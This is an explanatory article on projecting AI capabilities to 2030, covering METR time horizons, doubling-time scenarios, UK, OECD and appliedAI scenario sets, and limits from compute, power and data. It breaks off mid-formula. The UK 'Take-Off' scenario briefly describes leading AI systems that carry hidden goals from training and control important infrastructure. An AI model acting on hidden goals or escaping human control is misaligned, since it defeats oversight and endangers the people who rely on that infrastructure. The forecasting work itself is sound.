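# Projecting AI capabilities for a target year from scenarios

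## What a target-year projection is and the steps behind it

A target-year projection of AI capabilities is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do in a chosen year if stated assumptions about computing power, data and research hold. Many recent projections target 2030. Governments use projections to test policies against AI systems that do not exist yet, and research institutes use them to estimate the chips, money and electricity that further progress would require.

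A typical question is how long a software task an AI system will complete reliably in mid-2030. Length here means the working time that a skilled person needs for the task, however fast the machine is. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a way to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do, and the result was the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the procedure. People do a set of tasks against the clock, an AI model attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. In one common notation:

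P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

A model's task length at 50% success can be much longer than at 80%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, gives 217 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. If both values lie on one logistic curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over a third, and the length at 99% success is about twelve seconds. That last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a two-parameter curve is a poor guide so far from its middle. Still,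 the lengths differ enough that a question about what a model can do "reliably" needs to specify a success rate before it can be answered.

According to METR (2026), a time horizon is the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that an AI system can replace at a stated success rate, not the time the system can work unattended. The figure is also imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

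Hobbs and colleagues answer the 2030 question four times over, with four rules for what happens to the doubling time, which they put at seven months in the data they had. Counting from August 2025, with seven months for the first doubling, the rules lead to these lengths at 80% success:

| Rule | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls after one more doubling | 52 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 12 hours |
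| Doubling every seven months continues | about 150 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | more than a month |

They do not extrapolate past one month because they assume the measure stops being useful there. They define a month as 43,830 minutes, which counts every hour of a calendar month. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long. The 150 hours in the third row are closer to an employee's working month.

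The starting values are also out of date. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a METR reading of 12 hours at roughly 50% success for February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand and should be treated with some caution, but a projection made in late 2026 would start from a higher value and probably use a shorter doubling time.

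### The level question and the date question

A target-year projection estimates how capable AI will be at a given date, whereas public argument about AI is more often about when it will reach a given milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, identifies the arrival date of human-level general intelligence as a central question for decision-makers. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it.

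With a known curve the two questions are the same question. Suppose task length L starts at L₀ at time t₀ and doubles every D months:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Solving for time gives the date at which the curve reaches some milestone length M:

t = t₀ + D × log₂(M / L₀)

With L₀ at 26 minutes and D at seven months, the first formula gives about 150 hours for mid-2030. For 150 hours, the second formula gives 8.4 doublings, or 59 months, which leads back to mid-2030.

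Measurement error affects the projected level for 2030 and the projected date of a milestone differently. If the true starting task length is smaller than the measured one by a factor of k, the projected 2030 level is too high by the same factor, and the milestone arrives D × log₂(k) months later than projected, where D is the doubling time in months. This delay is small when the doubling time is short. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a tenfold error, which changes the arrival time by only around two years (3.3 doublings of seven months each).

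Under the rule that each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the projection reaches 12-hour tasks in mid-2030. With the same tenfold error in the starting value, it reaches them around the beginning of 2040. The curve flattens as the doublings slow, so an error of the same size shifts the date by many more years.

The stalling rule gives an even less reliable date. Its projection levels off at 52 minutes, so it never reaches a milestone of one hour. Had GPT-5's true figure been 31 minutes rather than 26, the projection would level off at 62 minutes and would have reached the milestone in early 2026. That five-minute difference is well inside METR's usual error bars and moves the plateau by only ten minutes, yet it determines whether the milestone is ever reached. As a rule of thumb, the error in the date is the error in the level divided by the slope of the curve, so when the slope is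 close to zero, a small error in the level can shift the date by almost any amount.

When progress is fast and its rate is uncertain, the date a capability arrives can be easier to state than the level reached by a given year. If task lengths double every four months instead of seven, the projected task length for mid-2030 is about 80 times higher, because the faster rate compounds for five years. The date for 150-hour tasks moves by only about two years, to mid-2028. Dates can still vary widely, however. Hobbs and colleagues' accelerating outcome for 2030 would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. They call their choice of 10% "relatively arbitrary".

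The formula also assumes that every doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. The re-analysis found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time fitted to the years when models crossed the easier range may therefore overstate progress in later years, although later measurements show no sign of a slowdown so far.

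Forecasts of when an AI capability will arrive also depend heavily on how it is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, how the question is framed can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

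The four lengths in the table are projections. A projection describes what follows if a scenario's assumptions hold, without implying that they will. A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about how the drivers of AI progress develop up to the target year. A forecast, by contrast, is what someone expects to happen, with a probability.

A projection states what follows from an assumption, as in "If task lengths keep doubling every seven months, the 80% figure reaches 150 hours in mid-2030." Anyone can check that today with a calculator. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, as in "There is a 40% chance that the figure exceeds 150 hours in mid-2030," and readers can't check it against the outcome until then.

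Official bodies tend to publish projections without saying how likely they are. Hobbs and colleagues describe scenarios ranging from a plateau near the level of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people. They assign no probabilities to these scenarios and find the evidence too thin to discount any of them. The Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

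Sarma and colleagues answer the objection that a planner with a budget needs odds by arguing that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable each one is. They think governments should treat AI forecasts the same way. This approach works for deciding which emergencies deserve a plan, but it helps less with deciding how much to spend on each. People setting those budgets will use their own weights, whether or not they write them down.

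Writing them down is easy enough. The probability that the level in the target year exceeds some value x is

P(L > x) = Σ P(scenario) × P(L > x | scenario)

summed over scenarios that exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. Give the four rules in the table weights of 10, 30, 40 and 20%, and take each at its word: the chance that the 80% figure exceeds 100 hours is then 60%, from the last two. The weights here are invented for the example. All the forecasting is in them; the rest is projection.

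### From scenario to milestone

Hobbs and colleagues' four rules extend a curve in task length through time, with no chip or power station anywhere in the calculation. A staged method takes a longer route in linked steps, each of which uses the output of the one before:

scenario → physical inputs → effective compute → overall capability → specific milestone

The scenario might be that investment keeps growing, or that it dries up. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, for instance, assumes that developers keep scaling up computing power and examines what this requires in investment, data, hardware and energy. It considers such growth feasible to 2030. In its view, the most credible reasons the trend might break involve how society coordinates AI development, including investor sentiment.

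Physical inputs are quantities, such as chips, watts and arithmetic operations, that one can count without measuring how well any AI system performs. The central one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A present-day AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part). Hobbs and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. At exactly fourfold a year, it would grow by a factor of 1,024 in five years.

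Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. It includes this gain because better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. If training compute quadruples in a year while the compute needed for a given performance halves, effective compute grows eightfold. Training compute is at least in principle a count of operations, but the algorithmic gain is an estimate.

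To get from there to capability, forecasters need a scaling law: a formula, fitted to past models, that relates a model's error or score to its compute, size or data. A common form is

error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. With α at 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor. Hobbs and colleagues stress that scaling laws are consistent trends in past data and not immutable rules. They also point out that a model may keep getting better at predicting its training data without getting better at anything of economic value.

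This kind of error means little to people outside the field, so forecasters usually report overall capability as a benchmark score or a capability index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Some forecasters use the time horizon as the overall measure, and others use it as the milestone to be reached.

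A milestone is a specific capability together with a test that shows whether a system has it. The last step, getting from a projected trend to a date for a milestone, can be difficult. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) presented new evaluations of abilities that bear on AI research. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Even a perfect projection of the time horizon would not have given a date for that ability.

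Each link can introduce an error, and a forecaster who just extends the curve of task lengths avoids all of these errors. The argument for the longer method is that the drivers of progress may not keep growing as they have. Hobbs and colleagues note that access to energy could make the same rapid pace less likely after 2030. A projection that starts from power and chips can include such a limit in advance, while the curve will not reflect it until progress has already slowed.

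### Where the vocabulary comes from

Climate researchers have long worked this way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios for the next round of global climate simulations. The work begins with storylines about society, technology and policy. Integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and land use together, turn the storylines into paths for emissions and land use. Earth system models then simulate how the planet responds. Their results are too coarse for a town or a river basin, so researchers who study local impacts derive finer detail from them, which is called downscaling. These researchers also correct for the models' systematic departures from observed conditions.

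The procedure is slow. In the previous round, getting from the first models' data to the final climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and impact studies could start only afterwards, when several of the projected years had already passed. The procedure can also understate uncertainty. Earlier rounds gave the Earth system models preset carbon dioxide concentrations. For most simulations in the new round, modellers will supply emissions and let each model calculate the concentration, which Van Vuuren and colleagues expect will widen the range of outcomes and better represent the real uncertainty.

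The word "downscaling" suits the last step of an AI projection, whether or not the rest of the climate comparison holds. A forecaster is downscaling when they project a capability index to 2030 and then work out what length of software task corresponds to that score. AI forecasters seldom use the word, and usually speak of two-stage methods or of a mapping from one measure to another.

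## Choosing the scenarios

Every number in a staged projection depends on the scenario it starts from. To write a scenario, a forecaster must choose which drivers will vary, decide how far each could move by the target year, rule out combinations that make no sense and hold everything else fixed. There is no standard procedure for this. CFG, a European think tank that built its own AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, combined parts of several foresight methods and doesn't present this combination as a general procedure.

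### Picking the drivers and setting their extremes

The British government's first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), shows the usual approach. Staff at the Government Office for Science drew up the scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They looked for factors that are both very important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. The first list had 27, including self-improvement, compute constraints, public sentiment and reliance on global supply chains. The staff then grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Every scenario included as background the developments the experts thought fairly certain, such as further gains in capability over the next few years.

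A long list of factors usually includes some that cause others. If two factors nearly always move together, treating them as separate mostly adds combinations that can't happen. CFG started with 25 factors, each of which could change a major decision on policy, investment or research, and kept nine that were as causally independent as it could manage. For example, it dropped a global recession, which would affect AI mainly by making it harder for developers to raise money, and job losses, which depend largely on what AI systems can do on their own.

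Forecasters disagree about whether compute should be one of the drivers. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, the appliedAI Institute's set of three scenarios for 2026 to 2029, requires a driver to be highly uncertain, affect the speed of capability gains and leave signals that observers can track. It treats the build-out of compute as fixed because a data centre takes two to four years to go from decision to operation. That is reasonable for a three-year window, but less so for a projection to the end of 2030, by which time data centres not yet approved could be running. In a staged method, compute is also among the first quantities the forecaster calculates, so it has to be able to vary between scenarios.

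GO-Science then gave each of its five uncertainties two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome was AI systems that improved gradually and only responded to requests, under human oversight. The high outcome was an early form of artificial general intelligence that set its own goals, improved itself and acted in the physical world without human input. GO-Science admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but it used them to narrow the scenarios to a manageable number and put the detail back afterwards.

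The extremes of a scenario range can go out of date. By the time the Government Office for Science published its new edition in June 2026, AI systems were already carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and the Office raised the low end of the capability scale. The lowest score now stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so none of the new scenarios covers a plateau at the 2026 level. Leaving out a plateau is a judgement about how likely it is, even if the scenarios have no percentages.

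### From 32 combinations to five

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To thin them out, GO-Science used morphological analysis, a method for working out which values of several related variables can occur together. The analyst compares every outcome with every outcome of the other variables and marks the pairs that can't coexist. Any combination that contains a marked pair then drops out. For n drivers with two outcomes each, the amount of work is

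combinations = 2ⁿ

pairs to check = 2n(n − 1)

Checking pairs saves no work with five drivers, which give 32 combinations and 40 pairs, but it does with nine, which give 512 combinations and only 144 pairs. Each marked pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, though earlier marked pairs may already have removed some of them.

GO-Science's coherence check left 13 combinations. Experts then voted, which helped to identify the five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. The other eight were left out even though they had passed the check.

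CFG published some of its exclusions, and they show how much judgement goes into even the first cut. Its nine drivers were yes-or-no statements, for instance that AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. It excluded four kinds of world:

- The United States and China race for AI dominance although AI can't yet automate AI research. CFG thought that AI would not become a high enough security priority in that case.
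- AI research is not automated and there is no reliable way to make very capable AI systems share their developers' goals. CFG considered the second problem less pressing without the first development.
- One developer leads all others by at least a year, America leads China by less than a year, and no multilateral agreement exists. This rule seems to take for granted that the front-runner is American, because a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both conditions.
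- Powerful models are available for anyone to download, yet no large-scale misuse follows. CFG found this plausible but less relevant to policymakers.

These rules alone would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG got down to about ten by grouping similar worlds and asking which groups mattered most for decisions. Most of the selection therefore depends on what seems worth showing to the reader, so a missing scenario isn't necessarily unlikely.

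### The 2026 edition

For its June 2026 edition the Government Office for Science kept the uncertainties much as they were. It separated labour displacement from adoption, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs, and it moved constraints such as compute and data under capability. That makes six uncertainties, each with a score from 1 to 5. On paper this allows 15,625 combinations. The office describes five, grouped under three capability trajectories:

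| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in some domains | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. Few organisations give AI much autonomy, and most jobs survive. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones, which spreads the economic benefits but also makes misuse widespread.

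The two middle scenarios differ mainly in what people do with the same technology. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030 and the profits go mostly abroad. In Take-Off, leading AI systems have hidden goals from training and control important infrastructure.

For a reader who only wants to know the level of capability in 2030, the five scenarios contain three answers.

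### The OECD's four classes

Hobbs and colleagues made the speed of progress the main variable in their February 2026 OECD paper. They drew on published research, interviews with nine experts and foresight exercises such as horizon scanning. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the result. They also extrapolated trends in task length, but only to make the scenarios more concrete. Their evidence runs to October 2025.

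| Class | Leading AI systems in 2030 | What people still have to do | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like those of 2025: fast at a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review results | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days | Define the task, guide the work, review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
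| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that take people about a month, but still learn poorly on the job | Set general directions and limits | Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks and revise their own strategic goals | Collaborate where necessary, and do much of the physical work | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

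Hobbs and colleagues hold the relative pace of different abilities roughly constant across the four classes, so robotics trails language in all of them. Eight variants, two for each class, relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, creativity and vision improve quickly but memory doesn't, and the systems fail at tasks that require retaining something new.

Hobbs and colleagues define each class by its result and list several possible causes. For example, progress might stall because larger models stop getting better, because investors withdraw or because policy halts development. Leaving the cause open is fine for testing a plan against a given level of capability. But anyone using these classes in a staged projection has to choose a cause first, much as in the UK narratives, because a withdrawal of investment and a technical ceiling imply very different amounts of compute in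 2030.

### How many scenarios, and how much of the world to include

Each extra scenario means repeating every later step, which is a good reason to use few. But with too few, plausible outcomes fall between them. The appliedAI Institute uses three: a Plateau with only marginal gains, a Continued Pace roughly like that of recent years, and an Accelerated Pace in which gains compound. Progress at half the recent pace doesn't clearly fit any of them. Hobbs and colleagues have a class for it, one of the two that best match what their experts expected.

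The speed of progress can also change before the target year. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid gains until 2027 followed by a plateau, which would leave AI much more capable than in 2025 but less capable than if progress had continued uninterrupted. A forecaster can cover such paths by varying when a driver changes, without writing a new story for each.

Deciding how much of the world to include is harder. The appliedAI Institute distinguishes its scenarios by the speed of technical progress alone and treats adoption, policy and social reactions as consequences. This lets a reader see what faster progress would do with everything else held equal. But adoption also influences progress. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if productivity gains are slow to appear, investment in AI may weaken, leaving less money for larger training runs.

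The UK scenarios do include adoption and politics, which requires some further assumptions. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption. It acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could keep adoption of very capable systems low, but none of the five scenarios is built around that case. For a capability projection, a sensible compromise is to include adoption and politics only where they change an input, such as investment or the supply of chips.

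### Whether to give probabilities

Unlike the two official bodies, the appliedAI Institute turns its scenarios into a forecast by giving them probabilities of 5% for Plateau, 50% for Continued Pace and 45% for Accelerated Pace.

One argument against such percentages rests on the Government Office for Science's distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and the office holds that neither more data nor calculation can resolve it. Another objection is that weighted scenarios must exclude one another, and the UK scenarios don't. The real future could contain parts of several or move from one to another.

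Adding detail makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario specifies six independent outcomes, each with a one-in-two chance, its probability is 1 in 64, and a full narrative specifies far more than six. Hobbs and colleagues also had the more practical reason that their experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

The case for probabilities rests on the planner's need for odds, which a simple rule makes exact. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of B in a scenario with probability p. It is worth taking if

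p × B > C

With p at 45%, the loss has to be a little over twice the cost, and with p at 5% it has to be twenty times the cost. The appliedAI Institute sorts its 33 proposed measures by the scenarios in which it recommends them. It recommends some in every scenario, such as unblocking public procurement of AI. It recommends others only in the two faster scenarios, which have a combined probability of 95%, and others only in Accelerated Pace, such as emergency fiscal measures in case revenue from taxes on labour falls quickly. The exact percentage doesn't always matter, since a precaution that would prevent a loss a hundred times its cost is worth taking at 5% as well as at 45%.

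An author who publishes a probability must also say what would change it. The institute lists events that would lead it to re-estimate the probability, including reports from several AI companies that AI writes most of their research code. It also cites a press report that AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this condition may be close to met.

However, the institute's figures are open to doubt. It justifies them with recent progress, heavy investment and the timelines of people who run AI companies, who have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress. It also states that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation, while some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted found a halt plausible. Both claims can be true if a halt is possible but unlikely.

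The boundaries between the scenarios are a bigger problem. The 5% probability for Plateau looks far too low if that scenario includes progress at half the recent pace, but is easier to defend if such progress counts as Continued Pace. The two faster scenarios are also hard to tell apart. One of the institute's markers is SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. A score approaching 90% indicates Continued Pace, and one above 95% indicates Accelerated Pace. A difference of a few points on a benchmark is a weak basis for dividing the other 95% of the probability between them.

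Hobbs and colleagues give no percentages, but they report that the performance their experts expected for 2030 matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, so readers can already tell that these two hold much of the probability. Probabilities probably work best when assigned to broad, measurable ranges of capability, such as an 80% time horizon below one day, between a day and a month, or above a month. The narratives can then be kept for testing plans, which they are good for.

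### Leaving out the policy response

GO-Science wrote its original scenarios "policy off", meaning they contain no new UK government policy to shape AI, and the 2026 edition follows the same rule. Officials need a scenario without a policy to see what the policy would change. If a scenario already included a new law on AI safety, adding that law would change nothing, so officials couldn't use the scenario to judge the law's value.

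The same rule makes the scenarios weak as forecasts. GO-Science calls it implausible that the UK government would do nothing to steer events before 2030. It also left largely favourable futures out of the original set, because most of the experts it consulted thought they would require government action. A reader who treated the five scenarios as a sample of likely futures would therefore be too pessimistic. Nobody can score the scenarios fairly afterwards either, because if a harm in a scenario doesn't occur, the scenario may have been wrong or officials may have read it and acted.

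The rule probably distorts projections of capability less than projections of harms or jobs, because it applies only to the UK government, and GO-Science warns against overstating any single government's influence on AI. Other states still act in the scenarios, with governments restricting trade in AI inputs in Slow Burn and allies agreeing on safety standards in Augmented Growth.

CFG made policy a separate driver. One of its nine yes-or-no statements is that at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement restricting AI development above some threshold. Because such an agreement could directly limit what AI can do in 2030, a forecaster should include it and assign it a probability. An official who wants to test the agreement's effect needs two scenarios that differ only in whether it exists.

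## Projecting compute, power and data

Once the scenario is fixed, the next step is to work out how many operations the largest training run of the target year could use. A spending figure alone isn't enough, because the same money buys more computing power each year and no developer puts all its chips into one run. Training compute can be split into five factors:

C = S × s × p × u × T

Here S is the value of the AI hardware in use, s is the share of it used for the largest run, p is the peak operations per second per dollar of hardware, u is the fraction of that peak reached in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

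Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives values for the start of 2025, when the largest cluster cost about $3 billion (S × s). The common unit of computing power is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $24,000 to $48,000 with servers and networking. At $36,000 a chip, 40% utilisation and 100 days, the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's median case, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and runs get 13% longer each year. Over five years, these changes multiply compute by about 450, to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

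That is growth of 3.4 times a year, although Epoch AI presents the median case as continuing a trend of 4.6. The difference comes from the $200 billion spending figure. Epoch AI puts past growth in spending at about threefold a year, which would turn $3 billion into more than $700 billion by the start of 2030. It derived that threefold rate from the compute trend by dividing out hardware gains and run length, so multiplying the three together returns the same trend. Splitting compute into factors adds information only when a scenario changes one of them, for example when investors withdraw.

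The share s is probably the least certain factor. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* gave the best-supplied company 33% of AI capacity and assumed it could devote 80% of that to training, so a single run could use 26% of the total. Later evidence suggests a lower share. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers also use a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If the company devotes a third of its capacity to training instead of 80%, s falls to 11% and the largest possible run shrinks by more than half. But a developer can postpone experiments for a few months, so 11% may be too low for a company set on training one very large model.

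The length of a training run is easier to bound, because a developer that trains for too long risks losing to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumed that runs would last two to nine months.

### Three growth rates from GPT-4

A forecaster can also skip the factors and extend the total. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After seven years of growth by a factor g each year, the largest run would use

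C = 2 × 10²⁵ × g⁷

| Growth per year | Growth over seven years | Largest run in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2,187 times | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 4 times | 16,384 times | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5 times | 78,125 times | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

All three rates can sound like "continued growth", but the fastest leads to about 36 times as much compute as the slowest.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fourfold path gives 5.1 × 10²⁶ for that month. This match is limited evidence for fourfold growth because both endpoints are estimates. If the ratio between the two models is off by a factor of two, the growth rate could be anywhere from threefold to a little over fivefold a year, a range that includes every growth rate in the table. A fit to many models is better evidence, and Epoch AI estimates growth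 of about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six.

### The 2024 limits

Growth in compute can't continue if the chips or the electricity aren't there. A forecaster therefore works out the largest run that each input would allow and takes the lowest:

C_max = min(C_power, C_chips, C_data, C_money, …)

Epoch AI did this in 2024 for four limits in 2030:

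| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because each update to a model has to wait for the previous one, and larger models take longer per update. This limit is too high to matter before 2030. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by then, limited first by power and then by chips. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

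Epoch AI's power estimate started with US data-centre capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew by 15% a year. Epoch AI subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI and assigned 26% of the remaining 30 GW, or about 8 GW, to the largest training run. The amount left for AI is sensitive to the growth rate because it is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 12% a year instead, only about 20 GW would be left.

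Epoch AI estimated how much power a training run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 GW. If runs don't get longer, it would need about 17 GW, twice what the same analysis expected to be available.

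Taking the lowest limit also makes the result more pessimistic than any single row. Suppose each of four limits has an 80% chance of allowing a run of some size. The chance that all four allow it is 41% if the limits are independent and 80% if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch AI's simulation used partly correlated inputs, since heavy investment in chips will probably be accompanied by investment in power plants.

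### What has changed since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, reached a similar result with a simpler method. It extended the trend of four- to fivefold annual growth in compute to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The largest run would need about 10 GW of power. Epoch AI considered this an enormous organisational challenge, though developers could spread a run over several sites or build off-grid gas plants and solar plants with batteries. In its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI says power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, have also forecast that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW.

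Construction has kept pace so far. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1.1 GW of power and computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s. Running all of it for 100 days at 40% utilisation would yield 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly above the fourfold path for that date. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year.

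Chips look like less of a constraint than they did in 2024. That year, Epoch AI calculated that the fourfold path needed about 20 million H100 equivalents for the largest training run, or 100 million worldwide if one developer could get a fifth of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. Even if spending on chips stayed at the 2025 level, a 30% yearly gain in price-performance would bring the total to about 125 million by the end of 2029. The worldwide requirement is closer to 290 million if runs are shorter and less precise arithmetic brings no gain. Reaching that would require the capacity added each year to grow about 1.8-fold annually. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, with some signs of a further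 slowdown that are not statistically significant.

Money has become the more serious limit. The AI industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would increasingly depend on borrowed or outside money.

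The leading AI developers have so far been able to increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of the total. Each year through 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's total tripled. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their combined compute quadrupled each year while the total tripled, a 20% share would become 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Their growth would then have to slow towards the industry's. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

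The timing of this slowdown strongly affects a 2030 projection. If compute quadruples each year until March 2028 and then grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest run in March 2030 uses 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than half of the uninterrupted path. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, is more pessimistic and projects that growth will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029. If that means a doubling time three to four times longer, compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Starting that slowdown in March 2028 gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2030, close to the threefold path. Evidence as of late 2026 doesn't rule out either version. The fivefold path looks much harder to defend, since it ends at the very top of the 2024 range for power.

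### Data can be counted but not weighed

Developers can count training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived for getting the most out of a fixed amount of compute, D should be about 20 times N. Substituting this gives

C = 0.3 × D²

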